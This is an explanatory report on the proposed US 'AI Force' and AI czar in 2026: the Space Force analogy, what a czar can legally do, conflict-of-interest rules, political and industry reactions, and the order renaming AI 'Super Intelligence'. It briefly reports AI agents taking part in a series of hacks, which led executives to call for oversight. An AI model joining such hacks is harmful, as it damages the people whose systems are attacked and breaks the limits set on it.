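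The Pentagon seems to have kept quiet. Klippenstein writes of "Pentagon brass" eager to shape the AI Force but quotes none of them. Curi doesn't quote any either, though she suggested that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, would be an easy fit as czar if the AI Force were placed there. Officials had learned of the plan from a social media post, so their silence is not surprising, and it does not show whether they wanted responsibility for the AI Force.

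Two other defence outlets covered the administration's AI plans in November, after the government had adopted the term "super intelligence". Writing for Military Times, Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. In DefenseScoop, Vincent (2026) reported calls for more public information about the Pentagon's renamed AI office in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. By then, reporters were asking about an existing office rather than a new service.

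### Is there anything to build a branch from?

Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected to the comparison in comments to Defense One that Klippenstein quotes at length. Reiner called it "the shape of an answer, but without the substance". He argued that the Space Force works because "Congress can give it a doctrine, a budget ...", while "there's no equivalent for AI". He added that "this is more of an actual [Defense Department] lane". By "this" he probably meant space, which has been a military concern since the first spy satellites, while companies build most advanced AI for civilian customers.

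The claim about Congress is too strong if taken literally. Congress can appropriate money for an AI service and write pay and promotion rules for its members, as it can for any other service. Congress also did not give the Space Force all three of Reiner's items at the start. The Space Force wrote its own first statement of doctrine, published in 2020. Congress did not pass a personnel system designed for it until December 2023, when it let members move between full-time and part-time service without switching to a separate reserve.

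Reiner's argument is strongest on doctrine. Federal law, as published on GovInfo, makes the Space Force responsible for providing freedom of operation "in, from, and to space", conducting space operations and protecting American interests in space. A service can be responsible for what happens in a place like space, but AI is a technique that every branch uses, for jobs as different as scheduling aircraft repairs and picking out targets in satellite images. An AI service would interfere with the other branches' work if it took over all of these jobs, and would have little to do if it took over none.

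Congress could still give a new service a narrower mission, such as testing the armed forces' AI models, protecting them from theft and tampering, and training the people who run them. This mission would be coherent and important, since a tampered model could mislead every unit that relies on it. But a defence agency could do the same work, so it is not obvious why the mission would need its own uniforms and a seat on the Joint Chiefs.

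Computer networks are not a physical region either, but the Pentagon treats cyberspace as a domain of warfare, and some lawmakers have backed a long campaign for a separate Cyber Force. In June 2026, Stassis's *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* reported that a plan examined by two think tanks, CSIS and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, would require $10 billion and at least a year. A branch does not have to correspond to a place, so Reiner's objection cannot rest solely on the fact that AI is not one.

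Cyber specialists were much closer to having their own branch than AI specialists were. Cyber Command had existed since 2010 and had thousands of people in dedicated teams, whom a new service could have absorbed much as the Space Force absorbed Air Force Space Command. Even so, the Cyber Force was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. An AI branch would have had less to build on, so it would probably have cost at least as much and taken at least as long to create.

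Curi reported that far fewer federal employees worked solely on AI than had worked in space-related jobs when Trump created the Space Force. She gives no figures, and the comparison depends heavily on the word "solely". Nextgov reported in July that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, had almost 1.7 million users. Many people in the department therefore use AI, but few work solely on it, so it would be hard to decide who should transfer to a new branch. For example, an intelligence analyst who spends half the week improving an image-recognition model is valuable partly because she knows what the images mean.

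Congress could create an AI Force by law, as it did the Space Force, but it had no AI equivalent of Air Force Space Command to rename. This is the strongest practical reason to doubt the comparison, and it differs somewhat from Reiner's. Congress would have had to pull specialists out of the units that use them or recruit new ones in competition with companies that pay far more.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which Klippenstein describes as hawkish, was more hopeful. She saw the AI Force as a key way to build AI expertise in the Defense Department and the rest of the government. The shortage of AI specialists that Curi describes supports Siskind's argument, since it gives the government more reason to create a body that attracts and trains them. Trump's 2019 directive made a similar case for the Space Force when it called for proper career tracks in engineering,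 science and acquisition. Specialists may leave the Army if they can only be promoted by giving up their specialty.

But a civilian corps that lends people to whichever agency needs them would suit Siskind's wider goal better than a military branch would, and nobody would have to enlist. A military branch trains people for military work, so it is not an obvious way to supply engineers to the Treasury or the Department of Health.

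The Pentagon had already begun a related effort for its own needs in June 2026, when it started recruiting young technologists for two-year terms in what it called a "War Force", according to Tucker's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*. The programme needed no new branch and could start far sooner than one. Its weakness is the two-year term, because many recruits will leave about when they have learned how the department works. A permanent service would have a better chance of keeping them if it could offer enough interesting work and tolerable pay.

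## What would the AI czar do?

Curi (2026) noted in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar* that ten days after Trump promised to appoint an AI czar, nobody had spelled out the job's precise duties. The best guides to what a successor could have done are the general rules for White House advisers and the record of David Sacks, the previous AI czar.

### What a czar can and cannot do

A White House czar is usually on the president's own staff. According to 2009 testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, such czars are appointed by the president alone, hold no office in a department, and ultimately answer only to the president. In practice, they often report through the chief of staff.

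A czar can call officials from several departments to a meeting, and they will usually come, because the czar may be speaking for the president. He can also draft executive orders for the president to sign, negotiate with Congress and tell companies what the White House wants. According to the Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*, President Obama's counsel, Gregory Craig, defended czars in 2009 by writing that they advise and coordinate.

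The limits come from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which Halstead, of the Congressional Research Service, explained in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The Senate must confirm such officers, unless Congress has let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers without Senate confirmation. A mere adviser therefore cannot issue a binding rule, commit public money or prosecute anyone.

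The withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June shows the difference between influence and legal authority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the export controls, Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A czar could have urged him to sign it, but a letter signed by the czar would have had no legal force.

Even an office that Congress has created may have little direct power. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which does not control other agencies' budgets. At a Milken Institute (2026) event, he said that he and the budget director, Russ Vought, write a memo each year on the president's research priorities. Agencies use it to plan their research spending, which totals about $200 billion a year. The memo has influence partly because Vought's office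 reviews the agencies' budget requests. When a congressman asked Kratsios what authority he had over state AI laws, Kratsios replied that most of that work would fall to the Commerce Department, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Congress also has less control over a czar than over a department head. The Senate does not vote on the appointment, and the White House may refuse to let the czar testify. The Obama administration sent no witnesses to a 2009 Senate hearing on czars. Weaker oversight matters more when a czar is looking for "BAD" than when a czar is promoting investment, because a company under suspicion needs to know who makes the decisions and how to challenge them.

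### Sacks's part-time tenure

Sacks had raised money for Trump's campaign. When Trump chose him as czar for AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, Fortune (2024) expected him to act as a liaison between the president, Congress and the agencies that deal with digital assets.

Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep outside work but is bound by conflict-of-interest law. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. The limit suited Sacks, who wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

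Critics doubted that he was keeping to the limit. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which she and seven other members of Congress calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. Government guidance counts any day with more than trivial work, so it was unclear whether a day spent answering a few emails from California would count. Outsiders could not check the total because no tally was published.

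Sacks still accomplished a good deal. He and Kratsios wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). He also presided over a loosening of restrictions on shipping AI chips to China, Bose reported for Reuters. He coordinated the White House's position on cryptocurrency while Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal framework for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. Sacks supplied policy and pressure in these areas, but the Commerce Department is legally responsible for chip restrictions, and only Congress could pass the stablecoin law.

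Sacks had less success with a national AI law. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for one, and he said Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). Congress had not passed one when Trump promised a new czar six months later.

Most of this work promoted the industry. Sacks's tenure is therefore a fairly good model for the first half of Trump's September promise, to help AI grow, but it is little guide to how a czar would look for "BAD".

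On 26 March Sacks announced that he had used up his time as a special government employee. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The newsletter Wyde, discussing the cryptocurrency half of his job, reported that the White House did not intend to replace him. That report is weak evidence by itself, but the AI half also stayed vacant until Trump revived the title in September.

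Sacks seems to have kept most of his influence after losing the title. Curi found that he was still talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation, and he attended the president's meeting with AI executives on 29 September. His influence evidently depended more on Trump's willingness to listen than on his position. A new czar without that relationship might have had much less influence.

### The case for a single coordinator

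After Sacks left, several people shared his work. In June, Axios named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the people running AI policy "for now". Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon went to him with concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

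In remarks on Fox News that Klippenstein quotes, Kratsios argued for a coordinator. He said that the "implications of AI spread across so many different agencies" that having someone at the White House to work on them all was "really critical". Klippenstein found it unsurprising that a White House official would want the White House in charge. That is a fair warning about Kratsios's motives, but the dispute between Bessent and Cairncross supports Kratsios's argument, because a company with a dangerous model may not know whom to call when two officials disagree about whose job something is.

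It is less clear that a czar would have settled the dispute. A presidential adviser cannot give orders to the Treasury Secretary, who can take a disagreement straight to the president. The government may also have had a coordinator already. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, written when Wiles was no longer chief of staff, called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. But Axios had reported in June that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. She may have taken on more of the work later, or the two outlets' sources may have seen different parts of it. A chief of staff can settle disputes between departments more easily than a czar can, but has far less time for AI.

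### A surrogate for the industry

Curi's unnamed sources said the czar would probably be an experienced surrogate with Silicon Valley ties who could speak for the president and lead an AI "rebranding effort", a different role from the coordinator Kratsios described. In a Semafor opinion piece, *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, Gold (2026) likewise saw the announcement as an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity, and saw little reason to think a new adviser would succeed.

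The timing fits that reading, since the post followed a week of warnings from AI executives and poor polls on data centres. But Trump's advisers had not expected the announcement, so Curi's sources may have been guessing what he wanted, or describing what they themselves wanted.

One person could do both jobs, as Sacks did when he wrote policy and defended it on television, but the priorities would differ. A coordinator spends much of the week getting departments to agree on things the public never hears about, while a surrogate has to appear in public and make AI sound like good news. The surrogate would also be badly placed to look for "BAD", because announcing that a leading company's model had broken into somebody's computers would undo the rebranding.

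### The conflict-of-interest rules

A federal criminal law, section 208 of title 18, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know that it will directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The ban also covers some interests held by others, such as a spouse. A White House technology official accepted these terms in an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics.

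The rule covers advisers as well as decision-makers, so a czar could break it just by making a recommendation, which can count as substantial participation. A "particular matter" can concern one company or a clearly defined group of companies, such as the developers of the most advanced AI models. The rule usually doesn't cover broad policy for the whole economy, but it would cover much of an AI czar's work.

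An official whose investment creates a conflict of interest can sell it, stay out of matters it affects or obtain a written waiver. An AI czar with a large stake in an AI company could hardly stay out, because the conflict would cover too much of the job.

Sacks relied on sales and waivers. He and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him, according to a letter from Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). In March 2025, the White House granted him a waiver for the hard-to-sell stakes he kept in digital asset companies, reasoning that they made up less than 3.8% of his investments and were too small to affect his integrity. Sacks and his firm also kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, an ethics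 scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis.

Candidates from Anthropic or OpenAI would have had a harder problem. Both companies were preparing to go public, Anthropic perhaps as early as November and OpenAI the following year. A senior employee might well have had most of their wealth in the company's stock, so the 3.8% argument would not have worked. To sell before the offering, they would have had to find a private buyer, probably get the company's permission, and give up any later gain. If they kept the shares, they would have been advising the president on whether to restrict a model when the decision could change the shares' value.

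Curi concluded that the rules "could rule out" anyone from either company, though the White House might have granted a waiver. Someone from Anthropic was unlikely to be chosen anyway, because Trump had publicly attacked its chief executive days before he announced the job. The rules were a more serious obstacle for someone from OpenAI.

### The names of 21 September

Curi thought potential conflicts might lead Trump to choose an insider, perhaps one who would keep another government job. Three of the five people she named on 21 September already held government jobs, which gave them some of the practical power that a czar lacks.

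Scott Kupor directed the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring rules, and had been the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Choosing him would have signalled that Trump mainly wanted to promote AI and perhaps to recruit specialists for the AI Force. He could have helped find investigators, but nothing in his background suggested he would direct them against AI companies.

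Appointing Sriram Krishnan would have meant a return to Sacks's policies. Another former Andreessen Horowitz partner, he had been a White House AI adviser until the summer and played a central part in the AI Action Plan. But according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026), he had also helped broker agreements in May that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government could use a 30-day window before a model's release to assess its capabilities and security risks. This made Krishnan better suited to the second aim than his venture capital career suggests, at least if "BAD" included dangerous models and the companies cooperated.

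Chamath Palihapitiya came closest to the surrogate that Curi's sources described. He was an investor and former Facebook executive who hosted the *All-In* podcast with Sacks and others. He had a large audience but no government office, so he would have had to rely on persuasion. His business interests would have raised the conflict-of-interest problem again. Appointing him would have clearly shown that Trump cared most about public opinion.

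Of the five, Cairncross was the strongest sign that Trump meant to look for "BAD". He worked on cybersecurity and had been involved in the administration's handling of Mythos's release. But he would probably have concentrated on hackers and foreign spies and left fraud and consumer harm to others. His quarrel with Bessent also made him an awkward choice to coordinate departments.

Appointing Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would have suggested a military AI Force. Michael, a former Uber executive, had been the public face of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. He might have seemed tough enough to police the industry, but Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether he was enforcing the law or continuing the dispute. A company on good terms with him might have expected gentler treatment.

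None of the five was best known as a prosecutor or a regulator. If the list reflected Trump's thinking, he was more interested in promoting AI than in policing it, but the sources for the list may not have known what he thought. The next day Bessent, who was not on the list, emerged as a frontrunner, according to three people who spoke to Gold and Talcott (2026) for *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'*. He would have brought a Cabinet department's powers to the job. Gold (2026) then reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that Trump had said Bessent did not want it. In early October the job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was also not on Curi's list, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

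## How did officials, industry and critics respond?

Trump's post left so much unspecified that the people who responded over the next two weeks mostly had to guess what he was proposing. Several described the AI Force they wanted or feared. Many of the best-known political statements that month were about AI in general, and some came before the post, so they are only indirect evidence of views on the AI Force.

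### The White House and its supporters

People inside the administration were surprised at first but quickly began competing for the czar's job. Curi also described a "mad dash to imagine" what the new body would look like, which would make sense if there was no plan.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The White House will not say what Trump’s AI Force is*, reported on Monday 21 September that the White House had still not clarified whether the AI Force would be a military branch, a regulator or something else. She found no bill, executive order, budget or designated agency. The article describes only a lack of clarification, although its headline suggests a refusal, and officials may have had nothing to say.

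Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and former Navy commander on the House Armed Services Committee, praised the "AI Force Czar" proposal in a statement quoted by Klippenstein. He commended its focus on "accelerating American innovation and cutting through barriers that slow us down" and added, "China is moving fast. America needs to move faster."

McCormick's phrase merges the Force and the czar, which Trump had announced separately. The quoted words also leave out the search for "BAD", so he seems to have seen the AI Force as a way to speed up the industry. Part of his argument is sound, because data centres can wait a long time for permits and grid connections, and a czar with the president's backing could press federal agencies to hurry.

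But many of the barriers were not federal. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York had paused permits for large data centre projects. A White House adviser cannot order a state to resume them. The leaders of the biggest AI companies were also asking for a slower pace, and removing regulations does not address a company's own caution. McCormick could fairly reply that this caution would be dangerous if Chinese developers did not share it. That is an argument for pressing the companies to keep going, which is a different job from removing obstacles.

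The conservative site RedState was also supportive. Clark (2026), in *Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes*, endorsed Trump's attack on his opponents, and the article's summary presented the AI Force as part of an effort to lead in AI innovation. The headline's "rightly" applies to the attack, which a reader could agree with without having an opinion on whether the government needed a new body.

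### Republicans with complaints of their own

Trump blamed Democrats for the backlash against AI, but many Republicans were unhappy too. Their statements were about AI in general rather than the AI Force, but they matter because Trump would have needed Republican votes for any version of the force that required a law or its own budget.

Some of the unhappiness was about data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that the companies building them had dug their own grave, which Stan called an unusually direct break with a president of his own party. Stanciuc reports that on 18 September, the day before Trump's post, the House passed a bill on data centres' grid costs by 417 votes to 3, so almost every Republican must have supported it. She also cites Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, who said that fully supporting data centres was a losing position. His judgement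 deserves particular weight because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news for his client.

Trump had written that the campaign against data centres largely failed once communities saw the salaries and tax revenue. Stan disputed this, citing New York's pause. One state's decision does not show how the campaign was going nationally, and some towns surely welcomed the money. The House vote is better evidence against Trump's claim, because members from all over the country thought the costs warranted legislation.

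Republicans also disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, though others may have agreed but not wanted to tell a reporter.

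Others thought the warnings were a way to make money. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published four days after the announcement, Republicans in Washington seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrust the largest companies that make it. This suspicion has some logic, because a developer who warns that its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power, and might hope for costly rules that keep smaller rivals out. But the theory explains a chief executive's warning better than it explains Jacob Coxon's decision to resign from Anthropic and accuse his former employers of recklessness.

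These sceptics agreed with Trump that the warnings were false, but they distrusted the companies he had promised to "cherish". They might have liked an AI Force that investigated the big developers, but probably not one that promoted them.

On 2 October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, usually a staunch Trump ally, was leading a "populist push" against AI. The party was evidently still split two weeks after the announcement. Supporters of the AI Force could still count some of the Republican critics as potential allies, since many of them wanted something close to an official who watches the companies, but Trump would first have had to tell them that the job included this.

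### What leading Democrats had already asked for

Several Democrats had set out their positions in the week before the post, and none of those statements can count as a reply to it. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, an Associated Press report of 18 September, covers three possible candidates for president in 2028:

- Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order that day to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches", which let developers shut their systems down.
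- Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, gave a speech the day before about what his state was doing.
- Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a campaign rally the previous weekend that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and lead the world towards an AI treaty.

Newsom and Shapiro both conceded that states can do only so much about a global technology. "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job", Newsom said. That is an argument for some kind of federal body, and Trump's supporters could have cited it. But Newsom wanted the federal government to do more of what California was doing, including oversight before anyone is hurt. Trump proposed a federal body without new federal rules, while his Justice Department had orders to challenge state rules.

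Ossoff's list comes closest to an AI Force designed for policing. Without the new law he demands, though, his inspectors would generally need a company's consent.

The best answer from Trump's side is that prosecutors could bring a fraud or hacking case immediately. Congress had not passed a national AI law in the six months since the White House proposed a framework for one, and a treaty would probably take longer. This is a good reason to use existing law in the meantime, but not to rely on it alone. Colvin also noted that Democrats saw a political opportunity before the midterms, so their promises deserve some of the same caution as Trump's.

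### Improvisation, domination or a defence contract

The technology industry was also divided over the AI Force. According to Stanciuc, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, thought the White House was making AI policy on the fly and said the president "feels pressure to say something".

The circumstances support Kovacevich's guess about Trump's motives. Trump's advisers had not expected the announcement, and on the same day Trump posted a poll asking his followers to choose a new name for artificial intelligence. The industry also had reason to mind improvised policy, because companies find unpredictable rules harder to plan around than strict ones. In June, the government had restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a published standard.

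That week's warnings and polls warranted a response, and the president would understandably have felt pressure to give one. But a quick response is useful only if officials can act on it, and two days later they still had no order or budget.

An industry representative, whom Politico did not name, feared that the Space Force comparison meant the government would "use the Pentagon to try and dominate" AI rather than regulate it through civilian agencies. Klippenstein quotes the remark, which dates from 19 September. Because the speaker is unnamed, we can't tell whether they worked for an AI developer, a chipmaker or a lobbying firm, or how many colleagues agreed.

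The worry had some basis, since the Pentagon had fought publicly with Anthropic earlier in the year. But apart from the Space Force comparison, little in Trump's post supports it, because he meant to deal with harm through the courts. Lobbyists also commonly describe the worst version of a vague plan while they can still influence it.

Guillaume Verdon wanted something much closer to what the unnamed representative feared. Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware start-up he founded, and is known as a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a post on X that Klippenstein quotes, he wrote that any AI work on cyberdefence or biodefence should be under an AI Force contract, with "strict clearance/export control, just like any sensitive defense work".

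Under such a system, project staff would need security clearances, which the government grants mostly to citizens, after background checks. Export controls would restrict what staff could share with foreigners, including colleagues in the same building. The argument for these restrictions is that defence and attack require much of the same knowledge. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help an engineer fix it or a thief exploit it, and research on detecting a dangerous virus can help somebody make one.

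Taken literally, though, "any sort" of AI cyberdefence would include a bank using AI to check its own code for mistakes. The bank would need a government contract to look for flaws that criminals abroad could look for without permission. The rule would also shut out people the defenders need, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. Verdon's proposal makes more sense for a few projects with obvious potential for harm, such as designing countermeasures to engineered viruses, than for the whole field.

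Verdon and McCormick both welcomed the AI Force, but McCormick hoped to remove barriers, while Verdon wanted to place part of the industry under some of the strictest controls in American law. Verdon's position can still fit with accelerationism, because strictly controlling the two most dangerous uses might make it easier to leave everything else alone.

Colvin reports that before the post, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for greater government oversight after AI agents took part in a series of hacks. Pantazi likewise described the industry's biggest leaders as calling for stronger safety rules. Trump was thus promising to protect the largest developers from something their own chief executives had requested. A cynic might say they wanted rules mild enough to live with, or rules that would also bind their competitors. The second motive is respectable, since a company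 that slows down alone may simply lose customers to one that does not.

### Advocates of binding safety rules

AI safety groups had also stated their main objection before the announcement, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition partners sent to Senate leaders. The letter is a fair test of the proposal, although it was not about the AI Force, and Trump's post met none of its demands.

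David Sacks had already given the best reply for Trump's side at the Politico conference, where he called the United States "a highly regulated administrative state", according to ABC News. His argument about existing agencies is stronger than Trump's argument about the courts, because some agencies act before anybody is hurt. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews many medical devices that use AI before hospitals can buy them.

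But those agencies are responsible for particular uses of AI. No agency had a comparable duty to review a general-purpose model, which can both write a school essay and break into a database. The coalition's demand for examination before deployment was aimed at this gap, which the existing rules Sacks listed do not fill.

The AI Force could still have helped the coalition's cause indirectly. Audits require people who understand the systems, and the government had too few of them. If the new body had hired such people, even just to assist prosecutors, a later Congress that wanted binding standards would have had some expert staff to build on. For the same reason, an advocate of light regulation might have preferred the body to stay small.

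### Klippenstein on money and secrecy

Klippenstein made the most developed criticism of the proposal itself. He compared it to a Rorschach test because Trump had said so little that experts and executives could explain what he "meant" in whatever way suited them. He also expected the appeal to national security to move the work into classified budgets, so the public would pay for it without having a say.

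Klippenstein, who does not support the safety groups, calls himself a sceptic about the AI apocalypse. He thinks the argument over extinction distracts from who controls the government's response to AI. He was more worried about weapons people would build on purpose than about a system escaping control.

The first step of Klippenstein's argument holds up well, since the people he quotes did interpret the post differently. McCormick saw a czar for innovation, Leah Siskind a way to bring expertise into government, Michael Kratsios a coordinator in the White House, and Verdon a source of contracts. Klippenstein's evidence about money and secrecy is weaker. He writes that "some tech leaders" want their work absorbed into the military's classified "black budget", but Verdon is the only one he quotes. Verdon had asked for contracts and clearances in two fields, but a company can do classified work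 under a contract whose value is public. Klippenstein's "trillion-dollar Christmas wishlist" is a figure of speech, since the AI Force had no budget.

Klippenstein's comparison with nuclear weapons is more serious. He predicts a 50-year debate, full of conferences and treaties, during which governments build the weapons anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union did build tens of thousands of warheads while their diplomats talked, but arms control treaties later helped cut the world's total from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. He is right that debate does not prevent an arsenal from growing, but this history gives less support to his suggestion that guardrails and agreements are mostly unimportant.

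Defenders of an AI Force could reasonably reply that some secrecy protects the public, because publishing an unfixed flaw in a power company's software mainly helps attackers. They could also reasonably point out that the lobbying Klippenstein describes happened openly, in press statements and posts on X, before anyone had decided anything. If Trump had announced a finished plan, the same people might have lobbied for it privately for months. The second reply is only partly reassuring, because there may also have been private lobbying, which reporters usually miss.

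The proposal also raised a privacy problem that Klippenstein did not mention. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud may leave the best evidence in the conversation. An AI Force would have needed companies to scan their customers' conversations and report what they found in order to catch such people before any victim complained. Investigators who already have a suspect can ask a judge for a warrant, but a search through everybody's messages is much harder to reconcile with the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Civil liberties lawyers have long made that objection to bulk surveillance of phone records. AI companies already look for misuse of their own products. Trump's reference to the justice system might have meant that his investigators would get warrants as usual, but he would have had to confirm that before anyone could rely on it.

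### A serious plan or a distraction?

Other writers focused more on the post's quality than on its possible consequences. In *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, Yildirim (2026) called the post a "rambling rant" and noted that Trump gave no details of what the body would do beyond its resemblance to the Space Force. She referred to the body in passing as a "task force", which fitted the little Trump had said at least as well as "military branch" did.

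Stan also complained of a distraction, though a different one from Klippenstein's. She wrote that the poll on renaming AI had received most of the attention, although the post about the AI Force was "the one that contains policy". By the time she read the poll on Sunday, 62,329 people had voted on whether to call the technology Superior, Extreme or Supreme Intelligence. A day later, Stanciuc, writing for the same site, The Next Web, found no official document behind either post. Stan was right that the AI Force post mattered more, but it was closer to an intention than a policy.

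The responses differed most sharply over whether the body would be military, and people's answers tended to depend on which part of the post they took seriously. Those who noticed the word "czar", such as McCormick, pictured a civilian official, while those who started from the Space Force, such as the unnamed industry representative, pictured the Pentagon. Philip Reiner explained why the Space Force comparison failed. None of them had inside knowledge that would have made one reading more reliable than another.

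They also disagreed about whether the AI Force would regulate the industry, and military control did not necessarily mean stricter regulation. The industry representative thought Pentagon control would replace civilian regulation. Verdon wanted defence controls for two fields, while McCormick hoped for fewer restrictions. Trump's statements were closer to McCormick's position, because he ruled out hindering the industry and proposed no new rules.

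Kovacevich and Klippenstein were closer than they seem on whether the plan was serious. Both thought Trump had spoken before anyone had worked out the details, and the surprise among his advisers is good evidence for this. Kovacevich took the missing details as a sign of weak policymaking, while Klippenstein thought they made the proposal more dangerous because other people would supply them. Klippenstein's forecast was harder to judge by 3 October, since it depended on who would control the AI Force and how much money they would have.

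## Which other AI bodies and measures surrounded the proposal?

On 29 September 2026, ten days after he promised an AI Force, Trump signed the September accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement with six companies, and an executive order that renamed AI throughout the executive branch. Neither document set up the AI Force. By then, several federal bodies were already doing work that it might have done.

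### The order that renamed AI

The White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the administration's official name for AI. Under its main clause, the executive branch "shall use" the new terms and "will not acknowledge" the old ones "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks how agencies carried out the order.

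Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the clause covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It sets no deadline for the switch, so a department that was slow to change its website had not violated it.

Taken literally, the order's refusal to acknowledge the old words might oblige an official to disregard a company's letter because it says "AI". The State Department seems to have read the order less strictly. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department's internal cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records alone.

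Statutes are an exception because a president cannot rewrite them. Agencies also do not have to change regulations, contracts, grants or other documents they have already issued. An official may therefore have to write "SI" in a press release about a law that says "AI".

Another clause defines Super Intelligence by borrowing the existing legal definition of AI from *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which describes a "machine-based system" that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition would probably cover an ordinary spam filter, whereas the technology industry usually keeps "superintelligence" for systems well beyond human ability.

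The order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation. He had to suggest a federal definition of Super Intelligence, consider changes to the existing definition of AI, and recommend any further executive action. No new definition seems to have become public by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave only the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, since he owed the proposal to the president, not the public. The legislation would have no legal effect until Congress passed it.

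Trump tried out the new name for AI at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 research proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

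### Two vocabularies in one government

Agencies adopted the new name unevenly in the first weeks. A day after the order, the Pentagon announced an initiative called Project Meridian in the old terminology, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. AI.gov, the administration's AI site, used "AI" 45 times on 2 October. Inside the Suits found that by 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and did not use the old term.

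In December Giella found that officials were mostly complying, though some of the largest departments still mixed "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department called Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, has the acronym AXIS, which depends on the "A" in "AI".

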